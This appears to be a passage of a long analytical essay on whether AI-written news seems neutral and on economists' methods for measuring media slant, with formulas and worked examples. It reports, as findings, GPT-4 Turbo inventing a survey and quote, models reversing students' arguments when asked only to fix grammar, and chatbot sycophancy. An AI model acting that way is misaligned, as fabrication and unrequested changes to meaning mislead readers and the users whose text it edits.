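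Zoizner and colleagues did not ask participants about bias, so participants may have thought AI News was neutral and rejected it anyway. They trusted neutral headlines about as much as those that favoured their own party, so they don't seem to have been avoiding neutrality itself. The researchers suggest that people may fear errors or manipulation by AI, but a conjoint experiment can't establish why participants made their choices. It also forces a choice between two posts, whereas many people's real alternative to political news from an AI is something unrelated to politics.

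### What the meta-analyses measure

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which should give a more reliable answer than any one of them. Graefe and Bohlken express each result as Cohen's d:

d = (M_H − M_A) / SD

The effect size d is the average rating for human-written news minus the average for automated news, divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings, so a positive d favours the human. When researchers varied only the label, d was 0.5 for the credibility of the source and 0.3 for the quality of the article. JAMIE's advantage in perceived bias was about 0.4 in September and 0.3 in November on the same kind of scale. An AI label may therefore reduce credibility as much as it increases perceived neutrality, though these figures come from different experiments.

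When articles were truthfully labelled, by contrast, readers rated automated news higher, by 0.3 for source credibility and 0.6 for message credibility. However, the automated articles in those experiments may have been better written.

Graefe and Bohlken report that a human label alone improved readability by a d of 1.8, which is hard to believe. An effect that large would mean that the typical reader of a human-labelled article rated it more readable than did about 96% of those who read the same article with a machine label. Waddell's participants gave identical articles 5.65 for clarity under the algorithm's byline and 5.60 under the reporter's. Graefe and Bohlken's figure may come from a problem in converting the original ratings to a common scale. If so, their credibility figures could also be too large.

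Two newer meta-analyses also find that machine labels slightly reduce credibility. Wang and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, reviewed 30 experiments and found a small negative effect on credibility. They found no overall effect on how people evaluated the news, but the effect was more negative for social and political topics than for environmental ones. This counts against the idea that AI labels help most where politics makes readers suspicious. In 2026 Kim, Lee and Park combined 41 results from 31 studies and found a small but statistically significant credibility penalty for both the source and the message. The penalty seemed to vary with how value-laden the topic was, but not significantly.

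The two reviews appear to disagree about whether a machine label does more harm to machine-written or human-written articles. Wang and Huang found that the label lowered evaluations more when a machine had actually written the article, while Kim and colleagues found that it reduced credibility more when a human had. Both may be right, since evaluating an article is different from finding it credible. A clumsy article could confirm a reader's low expectations of machines, while a vivid human-written one might seem suspicious when labeled as machine-written.

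None of the three meta-analyses lists perceived bias among its main outcomes. Their credibility results cannot substitute for it, because a label can affect credibility and perceived bias differently. An average can also hide which ratings changed. In Waddell's data, the algorithm scored significantly lower on a three-item credibility scale, 5.04 against 5.24, but most of the difference came from authenticity, while ratings for accuracy and believability barely changed. If an AI label made an article seem half a point fairer but half a point less authentic, a scale that averaged the two would show no effect. A meta-analysis of perceived bias alone would be more useful here than another one of credibility, although there may still be too few experiments for a precise answer.

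### Which readers, topics and labels produce the effect

The neutrality effect is most likely among readers who notice that a machine wrote the text and who would otherwise suspect the author of taking sides. The abortion experiment suggested that strong partisans are among these readers. Waddell describes another experiment from 2019, on fiscal politics, in which a joint human and machine byline reduced perceived bias only among strong conservatives. But Jia and Liu found no benefit among Trump's supporters or opponents, so strong feelings alone don't guarantee the effect. It is unknown whether liking AI strengthens or weakens the effect, because it is unclear how the gun-regulation researchers coded their scale.

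The positive results mostly involve political disputes, such as gun regulation, refugees and healthcare, plausibly because few people suspect a weather report of bias and an AI byline can do little to reduce that suspicion. Yet when Waddell added contested claims to weather and market reports, the byline mattered no more than before. The effect may be more likely to appear with balanced articles than slanted ones, since readers have less to object to in the text and more reason to think about the author. The gun-regulation article fits this explanation, but Jia and Liu's neutral headlines do not. Researchers could test it by putting human and AI bylines on both balanced and one-sided versions of the same full article.

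The evidence on labels is just as mixed. In the gun-regulation experiments, an AI byline helped on average only when no journalist shared it. In Waddell's 2019 experiment with Fox News and MSNBC, by contrast, the joint byline did best for credibility. NewsLab, a website for journalists, summarises the results as favouring human and machine "in tandem" over either alone. The results may differ because the experiments measured different outcomes. A sole AI author may leave readers with nobody to suspect of partisanship, while a journalist's name may reassure them that someone competent was involved. An editor may therefore need one byline to make a story seem impartial and another to make it credible.

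## Neutral tone and neutral content

A machine-written text can seem neutral because of how it reads, even if no label tells readers that a machine wrote it. Chatbots tend to write evenly and politely, and readers can easily mistake an even voice for a fair one. But tone, the emotional and stylistic register of a text, is separate from slant. The two can occur in any combination, as in these invented sentences about a cap on rents:

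| | Balanced | Slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | "A rent cap would lower costs for current tenants but probably reduce the number of new flats." | "A rent cap would probably reduce the number of new flats, as several economists have noted." |
| Heated | "A rent cap would be a godsend for desperate tenants and a disaster for anyone still hunting for a flat!" | "Only a fool would back a rent cap, which will wreck what is left of this city!" |

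The calm sentence may be true, but it is slanted because it leaves out the tenants who would pay less. The heated one includes each side's main point, so it is balanced even though it sounds like a rant.

### Readers who don't know the author

In Clerwall's 2014 experiment, the students who read the program's football report without a byline found it descriptive and boring, but also objective. The experiment was small, so minor differences in the ratings could easily be due to chance. A match report also gives its author little reason to take sides.

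Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, ran a larger test with political news. In May 2024 they gave 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland two short excerpts each. Some read articles by journalists at SRF, the public broadcaster. Others read versions that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten from the full article or written from only the headline and introduction. Participants rated how biased, fair and objective the excerpts were before learning who had written them.

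On a five-point scale combining these answers, the fully machine-written articles scored 0.009 points below the journalists' and the rewritten ones 0.014 points below. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than 0.2 points in either direction. Readers therefore found the model's articles about as fair as the journalists'. The model's style may have given it no advantage because public broadcasters already write calmly.

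One of the machine-written articles, about cheap bus passes for young people in the town of Schaffhausen, shows how little such ratings establish about content. The model had only the information that the passes cost 300 francs instead of 500 and were proving popular. It apparently invented a survey in which young people welcomed the price, and a quote from one of them calling the bus "much more affordable". Both favour the scheme, yet the survey sounds as sober as the real figure that the journalist reported instead: young people had taken up just over 150 of the 2,500 passes in two weeks.

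### What makes machine prose sound impersonal

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six language models passages of about 500 words from thousands of human texts, ranging from academic articles to television scripts. They asked each model for 500 more words in the same style and compared the result with what the human author had written next. GPT-4o used nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, about twice as often as the humans did. These nouns make prose sound detached and let an author leave out who did what. For example, "the destruction of the village" leaves out who destroyed it.

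This style seems to come from post-training. The versions of Llama 3 trained only to predict text used most grammatical features at nearly human rates, while the versions trained to follow instructions did not. Ceron and colleagues found that most of the models they studied already matched the politics of their training data before post-training. If both findings hold generally, a model acquires much of its political leaning in pretraining and much of its style later, so its style may not indicate its politics.

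*Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2023) found more fear and disgust in human news articles than in those by four LLaMA models. The models used more numbers, symbols and auxiliary verbs, which the paper takes to suggest objective language. But accurate numbers can still favour one side, as in a report that lists only the months when employment rose.

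Machine prose also contains less of the author's own life. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Those who had it write much of their essay used about half as many pronouns as those without access, and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among these heavy users. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot, and those with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them.

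Hedging is a less reliable sign of machine prose. GPT-4o used words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, but every version of Llama 3 used them less often. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) also reports that six models kept recognisable styles of their own when imitating human reviewers, so there is no single machine style. Hedges can also create a slant. "Supporters point out that a cap lowers rents, while critics worry that it might discourage building" states the supporters' claim as fact but the critics' claim only as a worry. A list of considerations can also mislead if it gives one side's best arguments and the other's worst.

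Models do not always avoid emotional words, either. According to *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), machine-written scientific text contained more anger-related words than human text. In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. The models increased positive language by 37–54% and negative language by 24–38%, while the students' own revisions typically changed each emotion by less than 5%. These counts measure only vocabulary, and a sentence containing a grim word such as "fatal" can still have a calm tone.

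### Calm revisions that change the argument

The same essays show how a model can add slant while making prose more formal. One student weighed the benefits of self-driving cars against objections, including continued accidents and losses to other industries, and supported the cars overall. GPT-5-mini kept the conclusion and the benefits but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect and would need regulation. Another student argued that the cars' perks did not outweigh their cons. Claude Haiku, which the researchers had asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

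Abdulhai and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate a general shift towards favouring self-driving cars, but they identified that shift by reading the essays and do not give a count. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found that language models made people's writing styles more alike when rewriting their texts but kept the meaning. Both findings could be right, because a revision can keep a text's subject and nearly all its claims while reversing its most important sentence.

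### More extreme but less angry

AI help can also make a writer's opinions seem stronger while making the writer seem calmer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults about political proposals, such as compulsory Covid vaccination. Each participant rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own text. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of these paragraphs.

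About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, AI help made the same writer seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, but 3.7 points less angry and 4.5 points friendlier. A reader who took less anger as a sign of more moderate views would have been wrong.

AI-assisted writers may have seemed more extreme partly because their writing was clearer. Readers found the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer, and writers who seemed clearer also tended to seem more extreme. A muddled defence of a policy can leave readers unsure where its author stands, and a better-written one might reveal a strong opinion. But when Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers had said about themselves, AI help had made the impressions less accurate.

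The researchers also tried to remove the added extremity. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce it. Generating several drafts and selecting the one predicted to best match the writer's position reduced it from 7.4 to 3.4 points, but also removed about a quarter of the gain in apparent confidence, and writers liked the results less.

AI help made opinions look more extreme here but produced more neutral essays about money and happiness. A likely reason is that Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, at least as a number, while someone who asks a chatbot for an essay on happiness may give it no position to defend. If so, the same model may present both sides to one user and argue for one side with another, in much the same tone.

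### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for a similar combination in everyday political argument. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, covering the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and the same months a year earlier.

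They scored each comment's slant from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by its use of phrases that Democrats or Republicans favour in Congress. They also used software to estimate its toxicity, meaning the share of people who would call it toxic, and its hostility, meaning how close its words are to "hate". They then calculated a difference in differences:

effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22)

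Subtracting the earlier year is meant to remove seasonal changes. By this measure, liberal-leaning authors' comments became 0.0030 points more liberal after ChatGPT's release, and conservative-leaning authors' comments became 0.0026 points more conservative. Hostility fell by about 0.004 points in both groups. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 points, but the statistical evidence was weak. Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made the discussion more polarised but more civil.

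Their own figures suggest a different explanation for the change in slant:

| Change in slant after 30 November | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning authors | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative-leaning authors | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Slant barely changed when ChatGPT came out. Nearly all of the effect Wang and colleagues measured comes from the year before, when both groups moved towards the centre. They acknowledge that they measured a departure from that year's pattern, not an absolute divergence, but the pattern probably results from how they sorted the authors.

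They classed authors as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to the end of November 2021, which includes the "before" months of the comparison year. Someone who happened to use a few Republican phrases that autumn counted as conservative, so the conservative group's autumn comments were bound to look more conservative than usual. Afterwards, these authors would tend to return to their usual level, an effect called regression to the mean. The months around ChatGPT's release all fell outside the sorting period, so they show no such return. Subtracting the comparison year's change from the release year's change therefore produces apparent polarisation even if nobody changed how they wrote.

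Two other results fit this explanation. The effect was about four times larger among less active authors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to heavier use of ChatGPT, but regression to the mean is also stronger when researchers classify people from only a few comments. When the researchers moved the cutoff to the end of May as a check, both groups looked more partisan from June 2021, when the sorting period began. ChatGPT may still have had some effect on slant, but these figures are weak evidence of it.

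The fall in hostility doesn't have this problem, because the researchers did not sort authors by hostility. But it is small, about 3% of the standard deviation between comments. The months before ChatGPT's release also included the 2022 midterm campaign, and people may have calmed down once it was over. Wang and colleagues tested whether the election explained the change in slant, but report no such test for hostility. Hostility also fell in comments they classified as human-written. They suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms, but the end of the campaign could equally explain this drop.

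### Guessing which comments had AI help

Wang and colleagues had no record of which Reddit users had used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from longer comments, more passive verbs, wording that was predictable to an older language model, and the score from an AI detector that OpenAI released in 2019. The detector gave the average comment a 29% chance of being human-written, although most of the comments were older than ChatGPT. The researchers classed the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted. Because that share was fixed, the same method would class some comments as AI-assisted in any year, including years before chatbots were widely available.

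The individual signs are also doubtful. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used passives that name no agent about half as often as people did, though the ChatGPT of 2022 ran on an earlier model. After ChatGPT's release, the less active authors, whom Wang and colleagues consider its most likely users, wrote comments of almost the same length as before, and their comments scored slightly more human on the detector.

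These doubts affect the study's most interesting result. Replies classed as AI-assisted moved further than other replies from their author's usual slant towards that of the post they answered. This reinforced the shared position among allies and softened disagreement between opponents. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with what users show them. That is plausible if people paste a post into ChatGPT and ask for a reply. But the replies classed as AI-assisted were also longer. Most comments on the forum contain no partisan phrase and score zero, and a longer reply has more room to repeat the post's phrases, whoever writes it. Researchers could test the sycophancy explanation by giving randomly chosen users a chatbot for writing replies and comparing their comments with everyone else's.

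### What a reader can infer from a calm tone

When a person wrote the text, a calm tone may be some evidence of balance, because partisans often write angrily. As an invented example, suppose half of all human articles on a subject are balanced, and that 80% of the balanced ones but only 40% of the slanted ones are calm. Two-thirds of the calm articles are then balanced, compared with half of all the articles. Now suppose a program's articles are also half balanced, but it writes 95% of both kinds calmly. Only half of its calm articles are balanced, the same share as among all its articles. A reader can infer less about slant from tone when a program writes calmly regardless of what it is arguing.

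A reader can still infer from a calm tone that the text probably won't insult anybody. To judge its slant, the reader has to check whether it gives both sides' best arguments, whether it hedges only one side's claims, and whether it says who is responsible for what. Omissions are the hardest to spot because nothing in the text marks them. Reading a second account by someone with different views will usually reveal more of them than rereading the first.

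## How economists measure slant

Economists measure slant by comparing a text with the language or choices of people whose politics they know. In the best-known version, *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) places newspapers on a scale by whether their phrases resemble those of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. Wang and colleagues scored Reddit comments in a similar way, and researchers such as David Rozado have applied the idea to language models. The method doesn't rely on readers' impressions, so it can detect slant in a text that seems neutral.

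### Counting partisan phrases

In 2005, Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress tended to use different names for the federal tax on the property of people who have died. Opponents of the tax had coined the name "death tax", and a senior Republican aide recalled training members of Congress to use it. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times that year and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper's choice between the two names is therefore a clue to its slant.

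Gentzkow and Shapiro searched for such clues automatically in the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of what members say in Congress. They removed very common words such as "the" and reduced the others to their roots, so that "tax cut" and "tax cuts" counted as the same phrase. They counted how often each member used each phrase of two or three words. They dropped phrases that newspapers print very rarely, such as "yield the remainder of my time", or very often.

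To find the most partisan of the remaining phrases, they calculated a chi-squared statistic for each:

χ² = (R·D′ − D·R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

R and D are the number of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and R′ and D′ are the number of times they used all other phrases of the same length. The statistic is zero if both parties used the phrase at the same rate, and it grows as the evidence of a difference gets stronger.

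Gentzkow and Shapiro kept the 500 two-word and 500 three-word phrases with the highest χ² values. A simple ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would pick out the wrong phrases. Suppose speakers from each party say 10,000 phrases in total. A phrase that one Republican said once and no Democrat said has an infinite ratio but a χ² of only 0.00005. A phrase with 60 Republican and 20 Democratic uses has a ratio of three but a χ² of about 0.001, which is 20 times as high.

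Next they worked out how the use of each phrase changes with a legislator's ideology. As their measure of ideology they took George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in the legislator's district or state in the 2004 presidential election. For each phrase, they fitted a straight line across all the legislators:

f = a + b·y

Here y is the legislator's ideology, and f is the phrase's share of the legislator's uses of the 1,000 phrases. The intercept a is the predicted share when y is zero. The slope b is positive for phrases legislators from more Republican areas use more, and negative for phrases they use less.

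Finally, Gentzkow and Shapiro counted the same phrases in each newspaper and calculated the ideology that best fits its choice of words:

slant = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

Both sums run over the 1,000 phrases, and f is now the phrase's share in the newspaper. A phrase with a slope near zero barely affects the score. The score estimates how Republican a legislator's constituency would be if the legislator talked like the newspaper.

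### A worked example

Suppose there are only two partisan phrases, and that ideology runs from 0 for a typical Democrat to 1 for a typical Republican. This scale is simpler than Bush's vote share, and the values of a and b below are invented. A text uses "estate tax" 70% of the time and "death tax" 30% of the time:

| Phrase | a | b | f | b(f − a) | b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "estate tax" | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
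| "death tax" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Sum | | | | 0.32 | 1.28 |

The text scores 0.32 / 1.28 = 0.25, which is closer to the typical Democrat than to the typical Republican. The line for "estate tax" confirms this, since a legislator at 0.25 would use the phrase 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 70% of the time.

The invented values are close to the real proportions in Congress, so they also suggest roughly where real newspapers would fall. In 2005 the ratio of "estate tax" to "death tax" was 13.7 to 1 in the Washington Post and 1.3 to 1 in the more conservative Washington Times. The Post would score −0.04 and the Times 0.42. The order matches the newspapers' reputations, but even the Times would fall in the Democratic half of the scale.

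This is probably because "estate tax" is the tax's legal name, so reporters have a reason to use it whatever their politics. A reporter who used only that term would score −0.125, a more extreme score than the typical Democrat's.

### Why the scale has no neutral point

The middle of the scale is the halfway point between the two parties' language, and unbiased reporting would not necessarily fall there. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore say that their index can compare newspapers with one another but not with a standard of true or unbiased reporting. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that calling one newspaper "less biased" than another has no meaning in their framework.

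The average newspaper scored 0.47, meaning that its language resembled that of a legislator from a district where Bush won 47% of the two-party vote. Bush won about 51% nationally, and part of the gap could come from habits such as using a tax's legal name, rather than from a slight Democratic lean in the press.

Neutral reporting could also score on the Republican side. Republicans controlled Congress in 2005, and their proposals were more likely to become law. Puglisi and Snyder point out in *The Balanced US Press* (2015) that even a neutral newspaper might therefore quote them more than Democrats. Phrase counts alone cannot show how large either adjustment should be.

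Comparing texts avoids much of this difficulty. If reporters at two newspapers have the same reasons to use legal names and quote the majority party, those reasons shift both scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same. A researcher can therefore establish that a chatbot's articles use more Democratic language than a newspaper's articles on the same events, but not which of the two is closer to neutral.

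### Noise, readers and owners

The index is imprecise even for comparisons. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied their formula to the legislators, the scores correlated at 0.61 with the legislators' actual ideology. Ideology therefore accounts for 37% of the variation in scores (0.61 squared). The other 63% is noise, and the researchers assume that newspapers' scores contain about as much. The true share of noise could be higher, because they tested the formula on the same speeches they had used to build it.

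Newspapers' scores also correlated at 0.40 with ratings by users of the website Mondo Times. A perfect match was unlikely because most newspapers had only a few ratings and users judged the opinion pages as well as the news.

Gentzkow and Shapiro built the index to find out why newspapers differ in slant. Among 429 local dailies, those in more Republican areas used more Republican language, and the politics of potential readers explained roughly 20% of the variation in measured slant. Ownership explained about 4%, which was not statistically different from zero. Since most of the measured variation is probably noise, readers' politics may account for about half of the real differences between newspapers.

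The connection could also arise because newspapers change their readers' politics. To test this, the researchers used local churchgoing rates, which help predict how an area votes but are unlikely to be affected by a newspaper's slant. Areas that were more Republican for this reason also had more Republican-sounding newspapers, so newspapers do seem to cater to their readers.

### Counting citations of think tanks

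In *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), Groseclose and Milyo compared news outlets with Congress through the organisations they cite. They counted how often members of Congress and 20 news outlets cited each of 200 think tanks and campaign groups, such as the conservative Heritage Foundation. Each legislator already had a score based on votes chosen by the liberal group Americans for Democratic Action, with higher scores for more liberal voting. An outlet received the score of a legislator who would cite the groups in the same proportions.

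They modelled the probability that a legislator with score x who cites a group will choose group j:

P(j) = exp(vⱼ + gⱼx) / Σₖ exp(vₖ + gₖx)

The value v is the group's appeal for reasons other than politics, such as a reputation for good research, and g measures how its appeal changes as legislators become more liberal. Suppose legislators who score 40 cite groups A and B equally often, while those who score 60 cite A four times as often as B. The ratio doubles with every ten points, so an outlet that cites A twice as often as B would score 50.

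Groseclose and Milyo placed 18 of the 20 outlets to the left of the average member of Congress. The exceptions were the Washington Times and *Special Report* on Fox News. The Wall Street Journal scored as the most liberal outlet. Its opinion pages are conservative, but the study counted only its news pages.

These results depend on reporters and legislators choosing whom to cite for the same reasons. Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, gives several reasons to doubt this. Reporters may care more than politicians about expertise, and liberal groups may employ more recognised experts. The model uses one value of v for each group, for both reporters and legislators. If reporters cite a liberal group more often than legislators do because its budget analysts are good, the model can account for the extra citations only by giving the newspaper a more liberal score.

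Lobbying could have the same effect. The Heritage Foundation works hard to influence legislators, and if they cite it more as a result, newspapers that don't will look liberal by comparison. The error can also go the other way. As Groseclose and Milyo note, reporters who quote liberal academics on gun control may balance them with the National Rifle Association. If only the association is on the list, the reporters will look conservative.

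Groseclose and Milyo adjusted for signs of a group's quality, such as having staff titled "researcher" or "economist", and their results barely changed. Nyhan replies that these signs put the Family Research Council, a conservative campaign group, in the same category as the RAND Corporation, a large research institute. If the signs don't identify expertise, adjusting for them doesn't answer the objection.

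Another weakness is that one prominent dispute can change how liberal or conservative an outlet appears when it cites a group. Most people consider the American Civil Liberties Union liberal, but the legislators who cited it had an average score of 49.8, almost exactly in the centre. Conservatives had often cited its opposition to a campaign finance bill, and one Republican senator, Mitch McConnell, supplied more than an eighth of its citations.

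Groseclose later defended the results by saying that they agreed with Gentzkow and Shapiro's. But the two studies had only six newspapers in common, too few to validate either method, and the correlation between their scores was just 0.36. Nyhan shows that this correlation depends heavily on single newspapers. It rises to 0.94 without the Wall Street Journal, which Groseclose thought the phrase method had misclassified, but falls to −0.90 if the Washington Times is left out instead.

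Groseclose and Milyo chose the average member of Congress as the political centre, after correcting for small states' extra weight in the Senate and the District of Columbia's lack of voting members. This centre moves with elections. As Nyhan observes, an outlet would have to change whom it cites after a major election to remain unbiased.

Gelman (2007) was fairly impressed by the study but objected to the word "bias", because it implies a departure from an unbiased position or the truth, and the study doesn't measure such a departure. Groseclose and Milyo say they mean a preference rather than inaccuracy, and suggest that readers who dislike the word could substitute "slant".

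### Comparing newspapers with voters

Puglisi and Snyder set the zero point of their scale by comparing newspapers directly with voters. American states often let citizens vote on proposed laws, and newspapers publish editorials recommending which way to vote. The researchers collected 30,525 of these recommendations from 1996 to 2012 and classified each side of a vote as liberal or conservative, mainly by which interest groups supported it.

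Their main measure uses only votes in which the newspaper disagreed with the majority. Suppose 65% of voters support a higher minimum wage. A newspaper that also supports it could still be somewhat more conservative than the median voter, the person with equally many voters to the left and right. But if the newspaper opposes the increase, it must be to the median voter's right on this issue. The score is:

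score = (C − L) / (C + L)

C is the number of disagreements in which the newspaper took the conservative side, and L is the number in which it took the liberal side. A newspaper with six conservative and four liberal disagreements scores 0.2. A score of zero means the newspaper departs from the majority equally often in each direction.

The average score across all newspapers was 0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.14, so there was no clear lean overall. But the results differed greatly between issues. On gay rights, newspapers recommended the conservative side 3% of the time, while voters chose it in 68% of the votes. On the minimum wage, the figures were 78% and 14%, respectively. A newspaper can therefore average zero while disagreeing with most of its readers on the issues they care about most.

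A zero of this kind also depends on where and when people vote. If a state's voters become more liberal while its newspapers keep giving the same advice, the newspapers will look more conservative. A majority can also be wrong about the facts, so agreeing with it doesn't guarantee accuracy.

The measure applies only to editorials, because news reports don't tell people how to vote. To check whether news pages lean differently, Puglisi and Snyder counted Democratic and Republican phrases in both sections of 758 newspapers. The news sections were slightly more Republican on average, and newspapers with more Republican editorials tended to have more Republican news (a correlation of 0.52). This suggests that news pages are not far to the left of editorials, though the two sections could still differ considerably at individual newspapers.

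### Rare phrases and false differences

Rare phrases can make two groups' language look more different than it is. Suppose members of Congress say 1,000 different phrases, once each, and choose them without regard to party. Each phrase then comes from only one party, so a simple count would suggest that it reveals its speaker's party perfectly. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) show in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* that standard methods have a severe bias of this kind when the number of possible phrases is large compared with the amount of speech.

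Their solution is to demand stronger evidence before treating a phrase as partisan. Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2020), in *Media Slant is Contagious*, who apply it to local newspapers, write the probability that a speaker chooses phrase b as:

q_b = exp(α_b + φ_b K) / Σ exp(α + φK)

The sum runs over all phrases. K is 1 for a Republican and 0 for a Democrat, α_b reflects how common the phrase is, and φ_b is the difference between the parties. The researchers then choose the values of α_b and φ_b that minimise:

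(misfit to the speeches) + λ|φ_b|

The second term penalizes any difference between the parties, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a phrase that one Republican said once would get an infinitely large φ_b. With it, φ_b stays at zero unless a difference improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. Gentzkow and colleagues applied their corrected method to speeches from 1873 to 2016 and found that an observer could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase far more easily in recent years than in the past.

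Widmer and colleagues used their version to study whether Fox News affects local newspapers. They compared counties where cable companies had given Fox different channel numbers, which affect how many people watch it. Higher viewership made local newspapers' language more Republican, even in stories about local schools and hospitals that Fox doesn't cover, so the newspapers were not merely copying its stories.

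The correction reduces false differences, but a short text may still contain too little evidence to measure its slant. The average newspaper in Gentzkow and Shapiro's sample used the 1,000 partisan phrases more than 13,000 times in a year, while a chatbot's answer of a few hundred words may contain one of them or none. Researchers who use this method on machine-written text therefore need to combine many answers, and the result describes the program's usual output rather than any particular answer.

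### Classifiers that read whole articles

A newer approach uses a language model to judge each article as a whole. For *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026), Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx collected about 180,000 news articles that American politicians had shared on Twitter and labelled each one with the politician's party. They used most of the articles to train RoBERTa, a language model built for analysing text, to predict the party from an article's words. On articles held back from training, its accuracy averaged 82% across the two parties.

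Unlike a phrase count, such a model can use context, learning for example that "death tax" means something different in a sentence that criticises the name. But it processes only about the first 500 words of an article, so it misses any balancing material that comes later.

Boxell and colleagues checked the scores against judgements of political articles from 2013 by people who had not seen the outlet's name. The new classifier matched these judgements better than a phrase-based method trained on the same articles. When used to split the articles into a more Democratic and a more Republican half, it put over 70% of those that people found clearly partisan in the correct half.

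Comparing the classifier's scores with human ratings is a good test of whether it detects the slant that readers perceive, which is what its makers intended. It is a weaker test of whether the classifier detects slant that readers miss, because if a writer leaves out an awkward fact and no rater notices, a classifier that also misses it will appear correct. The scores are therefore less independent of readers' impressions than phrase counts are.

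The classifier may also confuse slant with news that one party likes to share. Boxell and colleagues found that newspapers moved to the left between 2013 and 2018, and several national papers, including the Wall Street Journal, moved rapidly after the 2016 election. Reporters may have started to write in a more liberal way, but a new Republican president also gave them more unflattering stories about Republicans to report, and Democrats would happily share those stories even if they were fair.

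A model could also learn to recognise particular newspapers instead of their politics. To test this, the researchers trained versions of the model without articles from certain outlets, then tested them on those outlets. Average accuracy was 77%, compared with 83% when the same outlets could appear in both training and testing. Most of what the model learns therefore applies to unfamiliar outlets. This is encouraging for using it on machine-written text, although it was trained on human journalism and an unusual style could mislead it.

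Boxell and colleagues used the scores to follow journalists who changed jobs. On average, a journalist's slant moved 77% of the way from the old newspaper's average to the new one's. It should have moved all the way if journalists simply wrote what their employers wanted. The researchers estimate that journalists account for 10% of the variation in slant between articles, though the cause could be their sources or subjects as well as their politics. An article's author therefore helps predict its slant, but usually less than the newspaper does.

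### Wikipedia and Britannica

*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) also uses phrase counts, to compare articles on the same American political topics in Wikipedia, which volunteers write, and Encyclopædia Britannica, which relies on experts and editors. An earlier version of the study had 3,918 pairs of articles, according to *Do Experts or Collective Intelligence Write with More Bias?* on the research blog beSpacific.

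Greenstein and Zhu distinguish slant from bias. Slant is negative for articles that lean Democratic and positive for those that lean Republican, while bias is the size of the lean in either direction. If one article scores −0.3 and another 0.3, their average slant is zero but their average bias is 0.3. An encyclopedia could therefore look balanced on average even if every article in it leaned toward one party.

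Wikipedia's articles leaned more towards Democratic views than Britannica's and were more biased. The gap in bias between paired articles was smaller when the Wikipedia article had gone through more revisions. Wikipedia's articles also tend to be longer, which gives them more room for partisan phrases, and the bias per word was nearly the same in both encyclopedias. A reader may therefore meet more partisan language in a whole Wikipedia article but will notice little difference in a single paragraph.

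The effect of revision is not entirely clear. According to Wikipedia's account of research on its own bias, a 2012 study by Greenstein and Zhu found that the encyclopedia's early articles leaned Democratic. The average slant later moved towards the centre, mostly because people added articles with the opposite slant, while existing articles changed little.

Comparing the articles' slant is sounder than measuring their bias. The articles in each pair cover the same topic, so differences in subject cannot explain why one uses more Democratic phrases. But measuring bias as a distance from zero assumes that an unbiased article would score zero, and Gentzkow and Shapiro warn that congressional phrases don't establish which score is neutral. If neutral articles on a topic normally scored −0.1, an article that scored zero would be slanted but measured as unbiased.

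### Quotations, topics and omissions

A newspaper that quotes a senator's attack on the "death tax" gets a more Republican score, even if the next sentence explains why the name is misleading. Gentzkow and Shapiro checked seven of their phrases and found that 10% of the uses were in quotation marks, with a high of 36% for "death tax". Ignoring all quotations would cause a different error, because a reporter can slant an article by quoting only one side. Researchers could calculate the score with and without quotations to show how much of it comes from the people a writer quotes.

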